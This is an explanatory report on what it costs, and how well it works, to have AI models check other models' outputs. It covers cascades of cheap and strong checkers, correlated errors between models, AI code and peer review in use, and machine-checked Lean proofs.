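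In 2026, decision models replaced MiniCheck as the leading checkers of claims against documents. A decision model reads a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns the probability of each answer. It writes no text, so customers pay only for input. TypeSafe's decision model, Jev, costs $0.042 per million input tokens, less than half the input price of GPT-6 Luna. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that decision models hold the top five places on the public leaderboard for LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark released with MiniCheck.

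Hobbs and Hinson tested two commercial decision models on the benchmark's 29,320 claims. Each caught about 67% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 11% of supported ones. If, as before, 2% of outputs are wrong, each caught error saves $50 and each false alarm loses $5, such a check is worth about 13 cents per output. Reading 1,500 tokens with Jev costs less than a hundredth of a cent, so the price no longer matters for this kind of check. With the same savings and losses, the check loses money when fewer than about 1.6% of outputs are wrong, even if it is free to run.

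Decision models can also grade work against written criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev and a rival decision model, Decider, with low-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at grading student answers, essays and chatbot replies. Jev made about 5,000 judgements for 6 cents. GPT-5.6 Luna cost 29 times as much and Gemini 3.8 Flash 325 times as much. Jev was significantly less accurate in 4 of 27 comparisons, and 11 of the others were inconclusive.

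### Sending only doubtful cases to a strong model

A cascade runs a cheap checker on every output and passes the doubtful ones to a stronger checker. If a cheap check costs c, a strong check costs C and the cheap checker passes on a share e of the outputs, the average cost is

cost per output = c + e × C

Because c is usually tiny, the saving depends almost entirely on e, the share of outputs passed on. Passing on 20% of outputs cuts the bill by almost 80%, while passing on 70% cuts it by less than 30%.

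Suppose a firm has 1,000 documents of 10,000 tokens each, and 20 contain an error. Checking a document with reasoning costs 0.6 cents with GPT-6 Luna and 49 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra. Assume that Luna marks 200 documents as doubtful, including 18 of the 20 with errors, and that Astra catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct documents. A caught error again saves $50, and a false alarm costs $5.

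| Method | Token cost | Errors caught | False alarms | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna alone | $6 | 18 | 182 | −$16 |
| Astra alone | $490 | 16 | 98 | −$180 |
| Cascade, unrelated mistakes | $104 | 14.4 | 18.2 | $525 |
| Cascade, shared mistakes | $104 | 16 | 98 | $206 |

Neither model is worth using alone, but the cascade is worth using in both cases. It costs $386 less in tokens than Astra alone. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, it also saves about $400 in false alarms, because most of the correct documents that Astra would have flagged are never sent to it. If Astra's false alarms are all on documents that Luna also flags as doubtful, the cascade saves nothing on false alarms.

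Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev's mistakes overlap heavily with the language models'. On the errors about which Jev was most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the mistakes were unrelated. A cascade does not send these errors to the stronger model, because the cheap checker is confident in its answers, but the stronger model would rarely have corrected them anyway.

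Their cascades therefore saved money but added little accuracy. With the low-priced language models as the second stage, no cascade that started with Jev beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. But on seven of nine test sets, a cascade matched the best language model for less than half its cost. The cascade's cost ranged from 6.6% of the best model's cost for chemistry answers to 99.8% for learners' essays, where Jev's confidence did not indicate whether it was right.

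How many cases a cascade has to pass on varies a great deal:

- In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), cascades with three models used the strongest for fewer than 30% of cases.
- Hobbs and Hinson's system accepted a claim only when two decision models both found it supported with high confidence. This settled just 20% of claims, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right. The other 80% went to a more expensive model. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company makes the system, say they tuned it for accuracy.
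- Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseCheck*, built a cascade to find factual errors in peer reviews of scientific papers. It passed 70% of review comments from Jev to GPT-5.5. On reviews of language-technology papers it cost 74% as much as using GPT-5.5 for everything, and was less accurate.

If the firm in the example had to pass on 70% of its documents, it would pay $349 for tokens. Even if those documents included all 20 bad ones, the net value would range from a loss of $39 to a gain of $111.

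A cascade also needs a rule for when to trust the cheap checker. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) sets the confidence threshold so that the verdicts agree with human judges at a guaranteed rate. A stricter guarantee costs more. In *Localize-Then-Decide*, one cascade reached a verdict on 93% of cases when the target was 70% agreement with people. Higher targets sent more cases to the stronger models and left more without a verdict, which someone would have to check by hand.

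Agreement between models can replace a confidence threshold. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), two models answer each problem, and the system adds two more to form a panel of four only if they disagree. The system matched the accuracy of always using four models at close to the cost of two. If the first two models disagreed on one problem in five, the average would be 2.4 calls per problem. But the system accepts a wrong answer when both models make the same mistake.

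Song and colleagues found a cheaper method than a cascade. GPT-5.5 rewrites each review comment as up to six explicit statements without seeing the paper, and Jev checks each statement against the paper. The saving is large because GPT-5.5 reads only the comment, which typically has 17 to 70 words in their data, while a typical paper has 8,500 to 14,400 tokens. The method was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 alone and cost half as much, or a quarter as much on the language-technology reviews.

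### Reading less and looking things up

A checker can often test a claim about thousands of records without reading them all. Lee and colleagues' system, Evergreen, uses a language model to turn each claim into a database query that calls a model to judge individual records. A query checking whether some reviewers enjoyed the chicken salad can stop at the first review that praises it, and one checking whether every branch had complaints can stop at the first branch without any.

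Evergreen reads the most relevant records first when a few examples can settle a claim. For claims about proportions, it reads records in random order and stops once the result is statistically clear. It also combines questions about the same record into one call and reuses earlier answers.

With Claude Opus 4.6, these methods cut the average cost from $15.88 to $5.05 per claim, a factor of 3.1, with no loss of accuracy. Early stopping saved the most. In a test with Claude Haiku 4.5, the claims it applied to cost 9.5 times as much without it. Switching to a cheaper model, the open-weight Qwen3-VL, saved even more than the query methods did, reducing the average to 18 cents. But the F1 score, which combines the share of false claims caught with the share of flagged claims that were false, dropped from 0.94 to 0.87.

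Random sampling can miss rare exceptions. Evergreen accepts a claim about all records once it is 95% confident that at least 95% of them fit. If exactly one of the 1,609 reviews mentioned vegan options, a random sample of 60 would miss it 96% of the time. But each extra record the model reads is another chance for it to wrongly report a counterexample. It did so on the claim about vegan options when it read every review, while Evergreen reached the right verdict from a sample.

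An organisation can also check only a sample of its outputs. Checking one in twenty costs a twentieth as much but catches only a twentieth of the errors, so it doesn't make each check better value. Sampling is mainly useful for estimating the error rate, which determines whether checking everything is worthwhile. If careful reviewers find errors in 2% of 400 sampled outputs, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.6% and 3.4%. That range is too wide to tell whether the rate is above 1.2%, where the free check in the earlier example broke even. A sample of about 1,200 would narrow it enough.

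Some checks need no language model. A program can look up citations in a database, as in the study by Kim and colleagues. It can also confirm that a court case exists, or compare a number in a summary with the number in its source. The last digit of an ISBN, the number that identifies a book, lets a program detect any single mistyped digit without looking anything up.

Lookups can catch serious errors. Hobbs and Hinson describe a US lawsuit in which eight of nine citations produced by a law firm's AI tool were fictitious. A search of court records would have exposed all eight. But a lookup shows only that a source exists. An AI-drafted message at Hobbs and Hinson's own company credited a lawyer with winning an appeal that he had only written about. The case was real, so a lookup would not have caught the error.

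Simple rules also settle few claims when the claims are written in ordinary prose. In Hobbs and Hinson's system, a rule that compares numbers and another that blocks doubtful approvals together settled only 189 of the 29,320 claims.

### Checks without an answer key

Most of these experiments use tasks with known answers. The mathematics and science problems have answer keys, and LLM-AggreFact supplies the document needed to check each claim. Researchers can therefore measure accuracy, but these tasks leave out finding evidence and deciding whether it is good enough, which is most of the work of checking many everyday outputs.

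Test sets also tend to contain far more errors than real outputs do. Half of the 32 claims in the Evergreen test were false. Using Opus, Evergreen caught all 16 false claims and wrongly flagged 2 of the 16 true ones, so 89% of its flags were correct. If only 2% of claims were false and the same rates held, 1,000 claims would produce 20 correct flags and about 122 false alarms, so only 14% of flags would be correct. The test produced only two false alarms, so the true false-alarm rate could be much higher or lower.

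Song and colleagues' peer-review test is closer to ordinary checking. Human or AI reviewers really made the errors, the relevant passage can be anywhere in a long paper, and only 4.8% of comments on language-technology papers and 2.5% on natural-science papers contain a factual error. A checker's score is how often it ranks a comment with an error as more suspicious than one without, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.5 scored between 63% and 68%, depending on the field, and the cheaper methods did about as well or worse. A lower price would let journals run this check on every review, but the check would still miss many errors or raise many false alarms.

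## Experiments on whether a cheap checker catches a stronger model's errors

If stronger models make errors that are harder to spot, a checker of fixed ability will catch fewer of them each year as models improve, and buyers will lose part of the saving from falling prices. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Variation in Verification* by separately varying the strength of the model writing the answer, the strength of the checker and the difficulty of the problem. They used GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and had every model both write and check answers.

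Each of the 15 models wrote 64 answers to each of about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and everyday-language reasoning. Each model then read a sample of answers from all 15 models, without an answer key, and reasoned about each answer before judging it correct or incorrect. The detection rates cover only problems that every model got wrong at least once. Without that restriction, the strong models' errors would have come mostly from harder problems.

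Qwen2.5-72B, one of the largest checkers, caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from the small Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same company, so shared blind spots may explain part of this drop. But nearly every checker caught a smaller share of the errors from stronger models in all three subjects.

Weak models often contradict themselves, make arithmetic mistakes or stop before giving an answer, and checkers catch these errors. Strong models tend to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which makes the error harder to catch. A separate experiment also suggests that plausible errors are harder to catch. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B was much better at rejecting wrong trivia answers when they were unrelated to the question than when they were plausible.

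If 2% of outputs are wrong and each caught error saves $50, a checker that catches 68% of errors saves an average of 68 cents per output, and one that catches 17% saves 17 cents. If the stronger writer also makes half as many errors, the 17 cents falls to 8.5. Fewer false alarms offset part of this decline, because the checkers accepted nearly all of the strong writers' correct answers.

Most of these models do not reason at length. The two reasoning models that Zhou and colleagues added as checkers also caught fewer errors from stronger models than from weaker ones, though the decline was smaller.

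### When a weak checker does as well as a strong one

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters that discard answers they judge wrong. The two were about equally useful on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and when a strong model wrote the answers. In those cases, filtering with either model raised the share of correct answers by at most about 10 percentage points. A buyer could save money there by using the cheaper checker, or skip checking and lose little.

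On problems of medium difficulty, a checker's accuracy rose steadily with its own ability to solve them. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Difficulty also caused false alarms, because checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject a correct answer when their own is wrong.

Small checkers look better on olympiad proofs. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models and two frontier models on proofs that experts had graded. They scored each model by averaging the share of flawed proofs it caught and the share of correct proofs it accepted. Scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models rejected correct proofs about as often as the frontier models or less often, with an average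 difference of 1.1 points, but the share of flawed proofs they missed was 13.3 points higher.

A checker weaker than the writer can also make the output worse if it is allowed to make corrections. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote a program, and another reviewed it without running the code and submitted a final version. The table gives the results for 116 programming problems.

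| Writer | Reviewer | Programs that passed | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 91.4% | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | $0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | $0.38 |

With GPT-5.5 as reviewer, 3 of Claude's failed programs passed and 13 of its working ones failed. Claude's draft with no review was the best value, costing about half as much as a GPT-5.5 draft reviewed by Claude and passing about as often. The sample is small, and the difference between the two mixed pairings could be due to chance.

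### Models share mistakes

A checker can't catch an error it would make itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a different measure, and finds that model judges favour models similar to themselves.

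Kim, Garg and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This overrated weaker models, especially those from the grader's own company, because mistakes they shared with the grader counted as correct. It underrated stronger models because their correct answers were marked wrong whenever the grader's own answer was wrong. A checker that reads the writer's reasoning can avoid some of these false rejections, which may be why Zhou's checkers rarely rejected strong writers' correct answers.

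Across the 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, checking helped least when a model checked its own work and most when the checker came from a different family. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. Qwen3 models also had little left to gain from a second check because they already rechecked their work in 96% of their answers, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3. A firm that uses one company's flagship model as the writer would therefore probably do better with another company's cheap model as the checker than with an equally able cheap model from the same company.

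*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether models are more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models. Six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without being told which model had written each one. The odds of acceptance were higher when the checker had written the answer itself, even after adjusting for how often each checker accepts answers in general.

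This bias varies widely between models. In *UDA* (2025), judges' preference for their own answers on one set of chatbot questions ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated their own work. An organisation would have to measure the bias for the models it uses.

### Why ten cheap checks can be worth only two

Low prices make it tempting to run many cheap checks in place of one expensive one. How much this helps depends on whether the checkers miss the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates the number of independent checks that a panel is worth with a standard formula from survey statistics:

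effective checks = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

If k checkers make errors with an average correlation of φ, they are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent checkers. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. When nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. With that correlation, ten checkers are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

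To see how this correlation affects detection, suppose each checker catches 60% of errors and an output counts as flagged if any checker flags it. A correlation of 0.391 would arise if every checker missed the same 21% of errors and each caught 76% of the rest.

| Number of checks | Errors caught if misses are unrelated | Errors caught if misses are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% |
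| 3 | 94% | 78% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 79% |

The last seven checks together add about one percentage point. At the prices given earlier for a 10,000-token document, ten checks with GPT-6 Luna cost 6 cents and one with GPT-6.2 Astra costs 49 cents. But if Astra caught 85% of errors, no number of Luna checks could match it in this example.

Adding checkers also increases false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs and these mistakes are unrelated, at least one of ten checkers will flag 65% of correct outputs. A majority vote reduces false alarms, but it doesn't catch errors that most of the panel misses. Kohli found that all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5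 and 2.5 points.

People disagree about many of Kohli's items, so errors may be less correlated where the right answer is clearer. Varying the instructions can also make repeated checks more useful. Naik and colleagues ran each small model 12 times per proof, using eight sets of instructions to look for different kinds of flaw. They accepted a proof only if at least eight runs approved it. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's average score from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the frontier models.

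If a frontier model costs 80 times as much per token and uses the same number of tokens per run, 12 runs of the cheap model cost 15% as much as one frontier run. This is good evidence that cheap checkers can sometimes replace expensive ones. But the team needed graded proofs to find instructions that worked, and many organisations don't have graded examples of their own outputs.

### Current models on code changes

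In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to review 1,000 past code changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that a person later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the changes were merged into the software and missed the other half. A model got credit if it identified the bug in its first five comments.

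| Model | Bugs that reviewers had caught | Bugs that had escaped review | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | $0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | $0.24 |

The cheaper models fell further behind Claude Opus 5 on the harder bugs. GPT-5 mini caught 69% as many of the bugs that human reviewers had found as Opus 5 did, but only 52% as many of the bugs that reviewers had missed. For Haiku 4.5, the figure fell from 54% to 36%.

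Cheap models are also improving quickly. GPT-5.6 Luna caught more bugs than Claude Opus 4.6, a large model from about five months earlier, at half the cost. A buyer who needs a better checker each year can therefore pay less, as long as cheap models improve at least as fast as the errors of the models they check get subtler. The benchmark doesn't measure whether this is happening, because every checker reviews the same set of code changes, dated from 2015 to 2026.

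Across the six large models, 95.6% of reviews opened the file with the bug, but only 56.2% identified the bug, so reading more code would not have caught most of the missed bugs. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because it was presented as working in both a code comment and the author's description. The models also did worse, by as much as 25.5%, on one company's private code, where fewer of the bugs were visible in the changed lines alone.

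Pooling five reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised its detection rate by only about 5 percentage points, at more than five times the cost. Pooling three reviews from different models did no better than pooling three from Sol, which fits the evidence that different models make some of the same mistakes.

Smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 150 code samples, at less than a third of the cost. That result may not generalise, because Haiku came last among the ten models that Yang and colleagues tested.

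The table doesn't show how many false alarms a reviewer would have to handle. Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and the benchmark contains only one known bug in each, but some of the other comments were probably right. *PROBE* (2026), which asked models to search whole code repositories, shows that a list of known bugs can leave out many real ones. The best of ten models found only 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed, and few of the models' reports matched those bugs. But a panel of model judges confirmed that most of the reports described real bugs.

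### Current models on proofs and scientific papers

Research mathematics is harder to check than olympiad problems, and the results depend heavily on how the checker works. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors. Google's tool, which divides the paper into parts and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 89.7% with the same model.

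The test did not measure false alarms. When Google offered an earlier version of the tool to authors at two conferences, 56% of respondents at one and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Jayaram and colleagues point out that repeating a cheap check is a poor substitute, because if each run raises ten issues and has a 10% chance of finding the critical error, someone must read about 100 issues to find it.

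Other tests of proof checking had both better and worse results. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested checkers on papers whose authors had later corrected an error. After eight runs, two checkers each missed about 40% of the known errors and raised several other issues per paper, some of which may have been real. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a checker that examined every step caught all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of 11 valid ones. Because there were only 10 invalid proofs, its true detection rate could be as low as about 70%. Ordinary model checkers repeatedly approved some invalid proofs.

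A small checker can fail badly at finding errors in scientific papers. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a changed decimal to percentages that added up to more than 100.

| Checker | Astrophysics errors caught | Machine-learning errors caught |
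|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence instruction | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence instruction | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Skepthical, the team's multi-step system | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| Two small models built for paper review | 1.1% and 2.3% | 1.7% and 2.8% |

The small models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, caught fewer than 5% of even the most blatant errors. Good instructions improved Gemini more than they improved GPT-5.5, so a firm can make up some of the difference between models without paying for a better model.

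For most systems, fewer than 10% of the issues raised on unaltered papers were clearly false. Mathematical objections were false much more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Skepthical raised about seven issues per unaltered paper, and only 3–4% were clearly false, but someone still has to read them all. Zubeldia and colleagues relied mostly on language models to decide which issues were false, so these rates are less certain than the detection rates.

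### Checks that a fixed, cheap model can keep doing

Some checks involve the same narrow question however capable the writer is, such as whether a source supports a sentence. The small checkers and decision models described earlier do this nearly as well as much larger models when given the source. But their main benchmark dates from 2024, so it can't show how well they handle claims written by today's models.

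Narrow questions also seem to help models catch their own errors. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) found that models describing a research question overstate what related papers have established. The same models recognised most of these overstatements when asked to check each paper's full text separately. GPT-6 Astra plainly said that an unstudied question was unstudied in only 8% of its ordinary answers. This rose to 95% when Zyskind built the answer from the model's own judgement and its separate checks of the papers. These were frontier models, so the result supports narrow checks more than cheap ones.

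Access to the source matters most when the model hasn't learned the material in training. Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers, caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, where models seem to have learned the literature better. Even with access to the cited papers, it missed about half of the citation errors in both fields.

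Checking whether a citation is real is an even narrower task. In new results from the test by Kim and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the more expensive Claude Opus 4.7 were almost tied overall, and their order reversed between the May and September runs. Both models were working from memory, so they could mistake a plausible invented citation for a real one, whereas a database lookup does not depend on how plausible a citation sounds.

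## What checking systems in use cost

Checking systems already in use show what a check costs outside the laboratory, and how much of the bill goes to model calls.

### Code review at $15 to $25 a time

Programmers usually submit each change to a program for a colleague to read and approve. Anthropic sells a system that reviews the change before the colleague does, and the company uses it on nearly every change to its own code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the average review costs $15 to $25 and takes about 20 minutes.

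According to Anthropic's setup guide, several agents read the code change in parallel, each looking for a different kind of problem. A further step checks the problems they report against how the code behaves and discards the false ones. The product costs roughly five to eight times as much as a single review by Claude Opus 5, which cost $2.97 in the test by Yang and colleagues. The extra agents and the filtering probably explain much of the difference, although the models and the code also differ.

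The filtering seems to save a lot of human effort. Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. On changes of more than 1,000 lines, the system raises an average of 7.5 issues, so at $5 per false alarm, the wasted effort costs less than 40 cents per change. In the earlier examples with cheap checkers, false alarms cost far more than the model calls. But the wasted effort here could be higher, because the 1% excludes wrong findings that engineers ignore without marking and correct findings that are too minor to fix.

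Before the system was introduced, 16% of Anthropic's code changes received substantive review comments, and now 54% do. At $20 per review, each additional change with a substantive comment costs about $53. The break-even rule also depends on the share of comments that led to a fix, which Anthropic does not give. If half of them did, each additional fixed change would cost about $105.

Catching rare, serious bugs could alone justify the price. In one case the system flagged a one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in to a service. If a failure like that costs $10,000, then $20 reviews break even when they prevent one such failure per 500 changes.

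Reviewing small changes costs more per issue raised. The system raises half an issue on average for changes of under 50 lines, so at $15 a review, each issue costs $30. For a large change reviewed for $25, each issue costs about $3.30. The true difference is smaller because the price rises with the size of the change.

Cost seems to limit how customers use the system. Anthropic lets them cap monthly spending and choose which projects to cover. They can also choose whether each change is reviewed when it is first submitted, after every revision, or only on request. Reviewing five versions of one change would cost about $100. CodeRabbit, a competing service, charges $24 a month, according to the news digest Briefly. Anthropic can more easily afford to review almost everything because it pays what its models cost to run rather than the list price.

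A human reviewer may not be cheaper. At $120 an hour, $20 buys ten minutes of an engineer's time, which is enough to skim a large change but not to read it closely. Anthropic reports that reviewers were only skimming many changes.

### AI reviews at a scientific conference

Model calls cost much less in peer review. The organisers of AAAI, a major annual AI research conference, gave an AI review to all 22,977 papers that entered full review for the 2026 meeting. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) that this cost less than $1 per paper and took less than a day. The total was therefore under $23,000, which OpenAI covered by donating credits. The team considers that sum a small fraction of the conference's budget, even without the donation.

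The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. To test the system, the team had a language model insert 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference. The system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt asking for a review. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors about significance (45%).

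Research prototypes cost about as much. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a reviewing system that reads about 429,000 tokens per paper, including related literature, and writes about 26,000, at a cost of roughly $1.20 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. At late-2026 list prices, the same tokens cost 6 cents with GPT-6 Luna and $4.47 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The reviewing systems that Zubeldia and colleagues ran through paid model services cost $0.34 to $2.41 per paper. Their own system, Skepthical, cost the most.

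Token prices therefore don't keep conferences from using AI reviews. But the AI reviews at AAAI did not replace any human work. Each paper still had at least two human reviewers in the first round, the AI reviews contained no scores, and committee members made the decisions. AAAI recruited more than 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as the year before.

In a survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the biggest lead in spotting technical errors. They also found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it overlooked points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their evaluation of the paper. Catching an error does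 little good if nobody acts on it, so this last figure matters most in judging whether the reviews were worth their cost.

### Costs outside the model bill

People have to read a checker's output, so the table adds an estimated cost for their time. The assumptions are two minutes per issue at $120 an hour for code, and four readers spending five minutes each at $30 an hour for a conference review.

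| | Review of a large code change | AAAI review of one paper |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | About $25 | Under $1 |
| Reading the findings | $30 | $10 |
| Waiting time | About 20 minutes | Under a day for all papers |
| Who decides | An engineer | Committee members |

If models were free, the code review would still cost $30 and the conference review $10. On these assumptions, AAAI's participants spent about $230,000 worth of time reading reviews that cost less than $23,000 to produce. If one paper in ten has an error that matters and the system catches 76% of those errors, each error caught costs about $145, including $13 for model calls. False alarms would increase this cost, but Biswas and colleagues did not measure how often the reviews raised them.

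Survey respondents complained that long reviews created extra work, and Biswas and colleagues think tighter length limits would easily fix this.

Settling disputes takes extra work. Authors whose papers reached the second round could reply to the AI review, and committee members had to weigh the objection against the reply. The per-paper prices from Zubeldia and colleagues leave out the cost of judging which of a reviewer's objections were right. Preparation also takes time. Before releasing the AAAI reviews, the team ran an initial 30% of the papers through the main stages and inspected the output by hand. At one minute per paper, the inspection would have taken about 115 hours.

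These accounts come from organisations with an interest in the result. Anthropic sells its code reviewer, and the team that built the AAAI system also designed its test and survey. The survey was voluntary, and authors returned only 575 questionnaires about AI reviews. A company that dropped its checker because engineers ignored the findings would have little reason to publish its figures.

The operators also don't count the errors that got past their checkers in normal use. Their figures show what a check costs and that a large organisation can run one on everything, but not how much loss it prevents. A company could measure that by leaving a random share of its changes unreviewed and comparing how many bugs turn up later in each group.

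### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians can have a program, rather than a person or a language model, check a proof. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, they write definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can verify every step. This check uses no tokens, and for a proof of moderate size it costs almost nothing.

Checking very long proofs requires a powerful computer. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, tried to check the proof and ran out of memory. He writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that he succeeded only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

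Writing the formal proof used to be the main expense. *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* (Thakker, 2026) cites an older estimate that a person needs 40 hours to formalize one textbook page. At that rate, Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take 5,160 hours, not counting the earlier results it depends on.

Language models now do most of the work of formalising mathematics. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes how he and a colleague formalised two of their joint papers within a month in early 2026. More than a dozen mathematicians in his field have since formalised their own papers, and Taylor gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a frontier model can follow.

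Hard proofs can still be expensive to produce. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time when a smooth force acts on the fluid. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *OpenAI发布722篇AI数学手稿，成果与验证引发数学界质疑* (2026) that agents found the proof in about 88 hours and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean. The whole process used about 300 billion output tokens, which would cost $12 million at GPT-6.2 Astra's list price.

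Thakker compares the AI system's 17 hours of running time with the old figure of 40 hours of human labour per page and concludes that formal proof has become about 10,000 times cheaper. The comparison leaves out the cost of the computing, so it doesn't measure the fall in price.

### Checking that the theorem is the right one

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the theorem as written in code, but a person still has to confirm that the code expresses the intended theorem. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right but allows zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution and the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a valid statement, although nobody could prove it.

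How long this takes depends on whether the definitions already exist in Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that experts have checked. The table assumes one minute per line at $120 an hour. The line count for the zeta function comes from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), and the others come from Xena.

| Statement | Lines to read | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
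| A region without zeros for the Riemann zeta function | 9 | 9 minutes | $18 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 | 93 hours | $11,200 |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | Over 10,000 | Over 167 hours | Over $20,000 |

The proof about the zeta function fills a 199-page paper. A specialist reading one page an hour would need 199 hours, at a cost of nearly $24,000. The Lean version cuts the cost of checking more than a thousandfold because Mathlib already defines the zeta function. For the finite simple groups, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. He considers the successful proof the strongest evidence that they are right, presumably because most mistakes in them would have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

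A mathematician checking a formal version of their own paper has an easier job. Taylor found that about 10 hours of classes had taught him enough Lean to do this confidently.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 was a large-scale test of these costs. About 45% came with some Lean code. Buzzard reports that of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who took the code as proof of the main result would have been wrong about 13% of the time. In mid-November, many of the other statements had not yet been systematically checked, though Buzzard saw no reason to expect them to fail.

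Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawn manuscripts and 14 repaired ones within days of the release. None of the withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code.

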